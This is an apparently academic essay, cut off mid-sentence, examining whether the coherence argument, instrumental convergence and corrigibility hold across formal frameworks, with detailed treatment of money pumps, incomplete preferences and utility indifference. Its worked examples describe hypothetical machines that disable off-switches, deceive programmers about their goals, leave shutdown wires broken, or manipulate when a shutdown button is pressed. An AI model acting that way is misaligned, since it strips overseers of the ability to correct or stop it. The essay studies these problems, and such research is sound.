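# Do alignment arguments survive translation between formal frameworks?

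## Three alignment arguments and the formal languages they are stated in

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to pursue the goals people want them to. Much of the theory behind worries about AI risk rests on three arguments. According to the coherence argument, capable agents will act like maximisers of expected utility, because other agents waste things they value. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means. The third argument is that corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept shutdown or correction without preventing, causing or manipulating it, is hard to build.

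Philosophers and computer scientists have since restated all three arguments in several formal frameworks. A formal framework is a mathematical language with its own primitives, such as preferences, states, causal graphs, players or learners. The restatements rest on different assumptions, and a conclusion proved in one framework can fail in another. This matters especially because the coherence argument supplies the picture of an agent from which the other two usually start.

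### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version for AI in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He calls a system exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever improving its position. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the faults they have found. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would look for every possible vulnerability in its own design and remove those that take few resources to remove, so that in the limit it would behave as a rational economic agent.

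A preference relation specifies, for each pair of options, whether the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. No utility function fits the cyclic preferences of the traveller above, because each option's number would have to be larger than itself.

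Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the point from rankings to quantities in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends with five apples and one orange. No single exchange rate between the fruits justifies all three trades, and Alice would have had three more apples if she had refused them all. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument covers only outward behaviour, so it does not show that Alice has an exchange rate in mind or which fruit she should prefer.

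Extending the argument from Alice to AI requires a further claim about what optimisation removes. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* contains the fullest informal statement of it. If humans can predict an incoherence in advance, and it does enough damage to be worth noticing, then the agent or its designers can also find and remove it. According to the page, this claim could fail if some incoherences are harmless, if some powerful systems never undergo the right kind of optimisation, or if there is an undiscovered alternative to expected utility. The page advises developers not to let safety depend on an advanced agent becoming coherent.

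*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the paper that named instrumental convergence, raises a related doubt. It considers agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, so that a bookmaker could arrange bets on which they are certain to lose. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Bostrom is discussing beliefs, but the same question arises for preferences of how often an agent will actually face situations in which the flaw harms it.

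In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley states the argument with two premises. The first is that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Together, these imply that such agents can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley denies the first premise, arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps (series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it worse off than it could have been for free).

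### Instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes "drives", tendencies that will be present in advanced systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The stock example is a chess robot. As *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) puts it, a machine that aims to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays none once it is off. The 2008 talk applies the same reasoning to space, time, energy and matter, which help with "almost all goals". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Most people fill in their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, without having a drive to do so.

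In Bostrom's formulation, which has become standard, some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds for "a wide range of final goals" and in many different situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the sentence that introduces the thesis, Bostrom makes the stronger claim that the means are useful for "almost any" final goal and that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. This is stronger because a wide range of goals could still be a small fraction of all possible goals.

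The argument for self-preservation also depends on conditions. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future will, under a fairly wide range of conditions, value its own survival to some degree. A program that can copy itself may place little value on any particular copy but a good deal on whether its successors keep its goals. The argument for unlimited resource acquisition depends more on how the agent is modelled. Bostrom notes that even a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources for ever to keep checking that it had made 32. This applies to an expected-utility maximiser that has no better option, since it will act for any tiny gain in certainty, but not to a machine that stops when it is sure enough.

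A second difficulty is the inference Bostrom marks with the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but concern for other people, fairness and the law would stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. An argument for catastrophe also needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, namely that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people who want a salary do not want that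 much power.

How much this weakens the argument depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one aim among several, Thorstad is clearly right. If it is a complete utility function that already includes the agent's scruples, then an expected-utility maximiser does pursue whatever is best on balance, and much of the gap closes by definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the second approach and counts a means as convergent if most final goals, picked at random, make it instrumentally rational to pursue. This leaves the question of whether the goals of the machines that people build resemble random picks, or whether training gives them scruples much more often than chance would.

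### Corrigibility

If almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and to keep that goal, its makers will have trouble correcting a mistake in the goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from this problem. Suppose an agent that maximises a utility function U learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Changing to U* scores badly under U, so the agent still has a reason to prevent the change, and possibly to deceive the programmers about which function it has.

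Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

They reject two obvious remedies. One is to penalise deception in the utility function. The agent then still has a reason to influence what its programmers believe, so it looks for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function. A machine tasked with maximising people's internal satisfaction, but unsure what produces it, would want to find out whether opiates work better than stimulants, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop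 it drugging people.

To have something small enough to prove theorems about, the paper narrows correction down to a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. A satisfactory utility function would have to meet five requirements:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
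3. It gives no incentive to cause the press.
4. It gives an incentive to build new agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal task.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by these requirements, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since 2015 on goals that are both useful and corrigible. The difficulty is partly in meeting the requirements together, since a machine that immediately shuts itself down meets the first two but is useless.

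### A machine, a task and a switch

One example is simple enough to restate in every framework. A machine has a task, and a person may switch it off before it finishes. Before the person decides, the machine can leave the switch alone or disable it.

Suppose finishing the task has a utility of 1, being off has a utility of 0, the person uses the switch with probability 0.2, and disabling the switch reduces utility by 0.05. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.8, and disabling it 0.95, so a machine that maximises expected utility disables it. If disabling the switch reduces utility by 0.3 instead, the expected utility of disabling it is 0.7, and the machine leaves it alone. More generally, let *p* be the probability that the person uses the switch, *c* the utility lost by disabling it, and *v* the utility of being off. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility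 of (1 − *p*) + *pv*, and disabling it 1 − *c*, so the machine disables the switch exactly when *p*(1 − *v*) is greater than *c*.

The familiar conclusion therefore depends on three numbers, and researchers have studied *v* the most. Raising *v* to 1 removes the machine's reason to disable the switch, which is the idea behind utility indifference. If *v* is above 1, however, the machine gains by getting itself switched off.

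This version uses only utilities and probabilities. Other frameworks add structure. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, such as "leave the switch alone and work until someone uses it". A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, "off" can be a state that the machine never leaves. A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow could run from the machine's decision to the state of the switch, and another from the switch to whether the machine finishes its task.

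In all of these, the person appears only as a probability. A game is a model in which several players choose and each player's result depends on everyone's choices, so the person can have aims and may know something the machine does not. An equilibrium of a game is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Learning theory instead drops the assumption that the machine knows from the start how its world works, so the machine may have to try the switch to find out what it does. Success is usually measured by regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the learner earned.

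### What it takes to survive translation

An argument survives translation into a framework if the framework can express its premises and the conclusion follows from them there. If the conclusion does not follow, we need to identify the assumption that made the difference, because otherwise we learn only that the two frameworks give different results.

The first condition is easy to overlook. If a model represents the person only as a fixed probability of 0.2, the machine cannot talk the person out of using the switch, so the model cannot test the argument about manipulation.

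If the framework can express the premises, the conclusion may follow unchanged, which is full survival, or it may follow with a different quantifier. In the example, "all goals favour disabling the switch" is false, since a goal with *v* = 1 does not. "Some goals favour it" is true, but too weak to be of much concern. The interesting claim is that "most" goals favour it, which is meaningless without a way to count goals. The power-seeking theorems address how to count them.

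Finally, a conclusion, whether reassuring or alarming, may be an artefact, meaning that it disappears when one changes a modelling choice that has no independent justification. Suppose a model gives the machine actions for doing its task but none for disabling the switch. The machine in the model is perfectly obedient, but the result fails once that action is added. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make simple agents stop when a button is pressed, and that the trouble begins when an agent can consider disabling the mechanism. The result is therefore sound for a washing machine, which has no such action, but it is an artefact when the model is applied to a system that can rewrite its own code.

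### What agreement between models is worth

Philosophers of science call this kind of comparison robustness analysis. Models in population biology all simplify heavily, and the ecologist Richard Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, the shared result probably does not come from the simplifications. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, placed the idea in a longer tradition of using several methods to triangulate on one phenomenon. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) explain that the idea is attractive because modellers could reach true claims from models that are inaccurate in important respects.

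Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that if we know one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true, but if they are all false, it is hard to see why their agreement should count as evidence. The models may give the same result because they share a false assumption, in which case adding more of them proves nothing. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that the method separates what follows from the models' common core from what follows from their simplifications. Philosophers still disagree about whether this amounts to confirmation. Harris, in *Epistemic value of independent lies*, lists Michael Weisberg among those who think it does. For Weisberg, a robust theorem states that, other things being equal, the result will occur if the common structure is present. *Derivational robustness and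 indirect confirmation* describes one way robustness can help, which is by showing that the auxiliary assumptions are not responsible for the result.

The objection clearly applies to AI theory. Soares and colleagues and Tarsney all assume an expected-utility maximiser, though Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical of the coherence argument for it. If both analyses find that a machine has reason to protect its switch, that is evidence about expected-utility maximisers, but not about whether advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers. Frameworks that drop the assumption are a better test, and so are experiments on trained models, which do not depend on axioms. The objection has less force against disagreement between frameworks. If a conclusion holds in one model but fails in another that differs in a single assumption, it depends on that assumption,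 whether or not either model is true.

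## What coherence theorems prove about preferences

The coherence argument needs a theorem that connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. The usual candidate is a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write X ≿ Y if the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent prefers X to Y if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, and it is indifferent if both hold. The theorem has four axioms:

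- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise, for any Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

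An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high under X as under Y.

To construct the utility function, the proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, say a cup of cocoa, the utility is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between the cocoa and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Independence then allows us to replace the cocoa with the gamble inside any larger lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to some overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

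The measurement fails if there is no single *p*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) repeats an example from the economist Robert Aumann. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. In between, there may be a range of probabilities in which the person has no preference either way, rather than an exact point at which the preference flips. The procedure then gives an interval, but the theorem requires a single number. Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026).

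The conclusion follows from the axioms, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a proof that the software Lean has checked. The theorem implies that an agent with incomplete preferences has no expected-utility representation. It doesn't establish whether the agent is worse off as a result, because it doesn't include trades or losses.

### Theorems that do mention loss

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. This requires more axioms, which still include completeness and transitivity. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's does not involve trades or losses.

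The Dutch book theorem starts from a sure loss. Suppose someone will pay or accept 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if the red horse wins, 30p for a similar ticket on the blue horse, and 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if either wins. A bookmaker sells them the 70p ticket and buys the other two from them, leaving them 10p down. Any payouts cancel, so they stay 10p down whichever horse wins. In general, a bookmaker can arrange a sure loss if and only if the person's prices break the laws of probability.

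The theorem does derive a constraint from avoiding loss, but the constraint is on beliefs. An agent whose probabilities satisfy it can have any preferences between violins and paintings. The theorem also assumes that the agent has one price for each ticket, at which it will either buy or sell, so it doesn't cover someone who buys at 25p, sells at 35p and does nothing in between.

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, because it is explicitly about dominated policies. For example, a farmer might not know whether the year will be wet or dry. Rice yields 10 units of utility in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, while millet always yields 5 and barley always yields 4. Barley is dominated, because millet does better whatever the weather. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities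 that gives every circumstance a positive chance. Rice is best if a wet year is likely, millet is best if it isn't, and no probabilities make barley best.

However, the theorem assumes the farmer's utilities from the start. It applies only to an agent who already ranks all the results completely and transitively, on a numerical scale, so it cannot show that an agent without such a ranking would lose anything. It also doesn't require the farmer to act on their own beliefs. A farmer who is 99 per cent sure of a dry year and plants rice expects 0.1 units where millet would give 5, but the choice is still undominated because nothing beats rice in a wet year.

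In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviews these theorems and others and finds three kinds. Some assume the axioms and don't involve dominated strategies, some involve dominated strategies but constrain only beliefs, and some assume completeness and transitivity at the outset. Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley objects that the derivation ignores completeness, and so treats any preferences without cycles as a full ranking.

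I think this much is simply correct as a reading of the theorems.

 

As a matter of logic, though, the coherence argument could still work if a separate argument showed that agents with incomplete preferences lose out.

### The money pump against incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent owns a violin, could swap it for a painting, and prefers neither. It may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap. Adding £10 to the violin shows which. An indifferent agent would prefer the violin with £10 to the painting, because any improvement to one option breaks indifference. If the agent still has no preference, it has a gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

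*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that the economic theory of revealed preference assumes completeness from the start. We therefore can't argue that an agent's preferences are complete because it has to choose something and its choice reveals its preference. The £10 test doesn't establish incompleteness on its own, because an agent that was indifferent in both comparisons, and so broke transitivity, would give the same answers. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

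No utility function can represent preferences with gaps, which are pairs of options that an agent neither ranks nor values equally. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utility, which contradicts the agent's preference for pepperoni.

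Now call the violin with £10 A+, the violin alone A, and the painting B. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A+. Someone offers B in exchange, and since the agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. They then offer A for B, and since the agent doesn't prefer B to A, it may accept. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with the violin but without the £10, which it could have kept by refusing to trade.

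The agent may make both trades, but it could refuse either without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and grants that it makes a poor exploitation scheme, since the exploiter may end up having just swapped a painting for a violin and £10.

Thornley's escape is a rule against choosing any option worse than one already turned down. Having given up A+ for B, the agent refuses A. Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down Z and must now choose between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because the agent prefers Z to X. Forbidding X would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer Z to Y. Both remaining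 options would be worse than Z, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken Z.

### Yudkowsky's counterexample

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the complete class theorem needs only completeness and transitivity, and that money-pump arguments can justify both. An agent with cyclic preferences, like Omohundro's traveller, will pay a penny for each trade around the cycle and end up where it began. If an agent has no preference between two goods, it has no reason to object to a swap, so Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. Combining these arguments with the complete class theorem would produce at least one coherence theorem, enough to refute Thornley's title.

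Thornley answered that the swaps work only on an agent that accepts any trade it has no preference about, and an agent following the rule about refused options doesn't accept all such trades. The penny trades establish acyclicity, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start, but transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C violates transitivity without having a cycle. Mongin's *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) had made the same point about the classic pump, which covers only cyclic strict preferences.

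Other commenters tried to extend the pump, and it works if the agent is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, the agent pays £1 for B and another £1 for A, then accepts C plus £1, and ends up £1 poorer. Thornley accepted this, but noted that it doesn't cover an agent with a gap between A and C. In that case, the exploiter would let the agent choose C over A, then charge a penny to move to B and another to move to A. An agent that knows these offers are coming can see that choosing C means ending up with A minus two pence, so it chooses A at the start.

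Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they lose a premise if his argument for completeness fails. He defends completeness without the other axioms, then uses it to defend transitivity, uses both to defend independence, and uses all three to defend continuity, for which there is only "almost a money-pump argument". *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* likewise argues that the money pump for transitivity depends on how we interpret cases like a choice between careers in law and music, where neither seems at least as good as the other.

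Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that can't be viewed as an expected-utility maximiser and isn't dominated. Without one, the objection was, one could just as well cite a rock, which can't lose what it values because it values nothing. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad example of incomplete preferences, since we can represent it as indifferent between everything.

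Alice, from Yudkowsky's fruit example, is a better case. Suppose she prefers one basket to another only if it has at least as much of both fruits and more of one. She starts with eight apples and one orange. If she knows the three offers in advance, she can trade her eight apples for two oranges, refuse the second offer, and then trade one orange for three apples, ending with three apples and two oranges. No other basket she could have reached has at least as many of both. Yet no fixed exchange rate justifies both trades, because she gave four apples for each orange and then accepted three apples for one.

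Someone maximizing a utility function that rewards a balance of fruits would also pick that basket, so picking it once doesn't show that Alice's preferences are incomplete. Her incompleteness would show only over several choices, for instance if she sometimes took this basket and sometimes the original one, and continued to do both even when the original had a ninth apple.

### A pump that forces the agent to pay

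Gustafsson has a stronger pump. Suppose the agent owns the violin and £20. It prefers more money with the same object, but has a gap between the violin and the painting whenever the sums involved are this small. It knows that it will face up to four choices:

1. Take the violin and £10, or go on.
2. Take the violin alone, or go on.
3. Take the painting and £10, or go on.
4. Take the violin and £20, or the painting alone.

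The agent can keep the violin and £20 by continuing each time and then choosing them, but Gustafsson argues that it will stop at the first choice and lose £10.

The agent reasons backwards from choice 4, where it has a gap and so might take either option. At choice 3, going on might therefore leave it with the painting alone, which is worse than the painting and £10, and can't lead to anything it prefers. A cautious agent would stop there and take the painting and £10. Choice 2 is therefore between the violin alone and the painting with £10. The agent has a gap between these too, so it might take either. At choice 1, going on might lead to the violin alone, which is worse than the violin and £10, and can't lead to anything better, so the cautious agent takes the violin and £10.

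The whole argument depends on the rule of caution, which Gustafsson derives from the simpler pump. The sequence of choices from A+ to B to A is irrational. If a sequence is irrational and the agent's preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. Gustafsson argues that it can't be the second, because only the options still available should matter at that point, and the agent has no preference between B and A. So the first choice must be irrational. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will do later, so swapping A+ for B is irrational in this situation even if the agent would have kept B.

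Decision-tree separability is the claim that only the options still available matter, and Thornley's rule violates it if we treat the rule as a requirement. An agent that follows the rule never takes the violin alone at choice 2, because it has already refused the violin and £10, and never takes the painting alone at choice 4, because it has already refused the painting and £10. Going on at choice 1 therefore leads to either the violin and £20 or the painting and £10. The first is better than the violin and £10 and the second is not worse, so the agent now has a reason not to pay.

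### Are such policies defensible?

Gustafsson considers several versions of resolute choice, the idea that an agent can avoid pumps by sticking to a plan. In one version, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. But if it has to give up its original preferences to avoid loss, that suggests something was wrong with them. In another, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson replies that the original problem doesn't include this option to bind oneself. In a third, the agent cares about whether it has been a victim of a pump, so "the violin alone, when I could have had £10 too" counts as a different outcome from the violin alone. Gustafsson regards this as caring about a sunk cost.

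Gustafsson's Conservative Approach is the version closest to Thornley's rule. Under it, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that this would block the money pump for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. At choice 4, the only reason not to take the painting alone was that the painting and £10 had been available together. That option is gone, so it is hard to see why taking the painting would be irrational.

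This is a reasonable objection to a claim about rationality, but it is weaker against a prediction about AI. Gustafsson argues that an agent may depart from the plan without being irrational, which doesn't show that following the plan is a mistake. An AI system could follow the rule every time, because its designers built it in or training favoured it, and it would avoid the loss without ever acting against a preference. If the system also knows that it will follow the rule, it seems perverse to insist that it should pay £10 to protect itself from its own later choices. Gustafsson accepts that the result may look puzzling in such cases, but defends it by appealing to separability.

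*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes this escape in a set of theorems. It calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force or even permit a sure loss. Under the proposed choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan previously beat. Like Thornley's rule, it uses the past only to break ties.

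Petersen builds on Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. All it requires is Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. The results then vary with how the agent makes decisions over time:

| How the agent chooses | What happens if it has preferential gaps |
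|---|---|
| Judges each choice in isolation | It may accept a loss, but its preferences don't force it to |
| Reasons backwards, ignores past options and follows Gustafsson's rule of caution | The four-choice pump forces it to pay |
| Looks ahead or reasons backwards, using Dynamic Strong Maximality | It avoids sure losses |
| Sticks to its original plan even against later preferences | It avoids sure losses by construction |

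For an agent that re-plans at each step, the guarantee of invulnerability under uncertainty assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards with Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't need that assumption. An earlier form of backward reasoning, which uses Bradley's rule without the clause about previously available plans, doesn't guarantee invulnerability. The preferences are the same throughout the table, so the agent's vulnerability depends on its theory of choice as well as its preferences, and no theorem about preferences alone could determine whether it is vulnerable.

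John Wentworth raised a different objection to Petersen's result, that even an agent that loses nothing picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen calls this worry trammelling, and answers it with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water. Petersen also proves a bound for cases where new options appear that the agent had never considered. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two within a class and none across classes, its choice always stays arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes.

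Petersen and Wentworth are both right. Petersen shows that the agent's preferences never become complete, and Wentworth shows that this may make no visible difference once the agent is carrying out a plan. For people who want to use preference gaps to make a system accept shutdown, the system's behavior after it chooses a plan may matter more than which plans it could have chosen.

### What remains without completeness

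Dropping completeness doesn't leave an agent without structure. Aumann began the search for a version of the expected-utility theorem without it in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved one. If the other standard axioms hold, there is a set U of utility functions such that

X ≿ Y if and only if the expected value of every *u* in U is at least as high under X as under Y.

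The set U is essentially unique. The proof assumes that the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, which includes any finite list of outcomes. The analogous result can fail for uncountable sets of outcomes that don't meet this assumption. If U contains a single function, the representation is the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Suppose U contains two functions, both of which count each pound as one unit. The first values the violin at 500 and the painting at 400, and the second reverses these numbers. Both rank the violin with £10 above the violin alone, so the agent prefers the violin with £10. They rank the violin and the painting in opposite orders, which creates the gap, and adding £10 to the violin doesn't change that. Adding £100 does, since the violin is then at least as good on both functions and better on one, which is what the agent requires to prefer an option.

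Similar results hold when the probabilities must also be derived from preferences. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* removes completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's standard axioms for subjective probability. The remaining axioms yield a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world. Nau needs a stronger axiom to turn this into a set of ordinary pairs of probabilities and utilities. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* obtains a family of utilities in a quantum setting.

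This representation is a natural candidate for a weaker coherence argument, but it doesn't follow from avoiding loss either. It assumes transitivity, independence and continuity, and Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for those axioms rely on completeness.

Philosophers also disagree about what an agent with gaps should do under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the violin and which the painting, and someone adds £10 to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of better prizes, so the principle of stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer it. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so the rival principle of statewise maximality permits it not to prefer the left one. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends stochastic dominance. The left box also ranks higher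 when a set of utilities represents the agent's preferences, because its expected utility is 460 on both functions and the right box's is 450.

### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

Even a perfect set of money pumps would not establish the second premise of the coherence argument, that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts this premise. As with Bostrom's absent bookmaker, a flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm until someone exploits it, which usually requires knowing those preferences and controlling something the agent wants. Satisfying the axioms also gives an agent little protection from exploitation, since people can use fraud, threats or better information instead.

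Avoiding exploitation also takes effort that could go into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. An AI system that can be exploited might not even choose to remove that flaw from a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then a successor without the cycle might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A, which the original system would regard as paying for something worse.

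Bales points out that company boards survive in competitive markets even though they often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. This shows that competition doesn't always eliminate exploitable decision procedures. The example is weaker evidence about systems whose opponents might search for such flaws much more thoroughly than a board's rivals do.

Bales also finds no true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome, but that isn't a guaranteed loss. And since any behaviour fits some utility function if we describe outcomes finely enough, we can't predict anything from the claim that an agent maximises expected utility until we know more about its utilities. Bales concludes only that pressure for competence will probably push AI systems towards avoiding exploitation, mostly in the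 situations they are likely to meet.

That pressure affects cycles and gaps differently. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money whenever someone finds the cycle, and the remedy is to change the preferences. An agent with a gap in its preferences can either fill the gap or remember what it has turned down. Training might still favour complete preferences, because they may be simpler to build and don't require such memory, but this wouldn't follow from any coherence theorem.

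## Shutdown as a matter of one agent's preferences

Designers who want a machine neither to resist shutdown nor to seek it can try to assign exactly the same value to being on and being off, or they can try to build a machine that doesn't compare the two. The first approach is older and keeps the machine's preferences complete.

### Compensating the machine for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI with uncertain motives and a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. A sufficiently intelligent AI would take control of the detonator or the person unless it was indifferent to the explosion.

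Soares and colleagues apply this idea to their shutdown button. Let U_N be the utility function for the machine's normal task and U_S one that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the machine receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction term. For a first action *a*, the correction is

θ(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*],

where E stands for expected utility. If running on is worth 10 and being off is worth 4, the correction is 6, and the machine gets 10 either way. Suppose it could prevent the press at a cost of 1. It would then expect 9 without a press, and the correction would bring the other case to 9 as well, so it does better to leave the button alone.

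A fixed bonus for being off is less reliable. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a press if the machine does nothing, and the machine can give up 1 unit of value to lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. It then prevents the press if being off is worth less than 7.75, causes it if being off is worth more than 10.25, and has no reason to manipulate it in between. That safe range shrinks towards a single point as the machine has to give up less to manipulate the press. The range also moves whenever the value of the task changes, and a fixed bonus, unlike the correction term, doesn't move with it.

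With the correction in place, the expected utility of any action equals its expected task utility given that nobody presses the button. The machine therefore acts as if it were certain that nobody will, and it has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire breaks and repairing it would lower task utility by 0.1, from 10 to 9.9, the machine leaves it broken. If selling the wire would raise task utility by 0.1, the machine sells it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists among the aims of this research that the machine should not want to prevent a press, should not want to cause one, and should want to preserve the button. The correction term achieves only the first two.

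Soares and colleagues also describe a problem they call managing the news. Suppose a task will turn out to be worth either 10 or 2, with equal probability, and the machine will find out which before the programmers decide whether to press the button. Without interference, the machine expects 6. If it can arrange in advance for someone to press the button whenever the news is bad, the button will stay unpressed only when the task is worth 10, so the machine expects 10. It would give up as much as 4 in expected value for that arrangement.

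### Thornley's theorem

These results concern machines that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a similar result from weaker assumptions. An agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The three actions change the probability of a press and nothing else, so manipulation is free. The theorem assumes:

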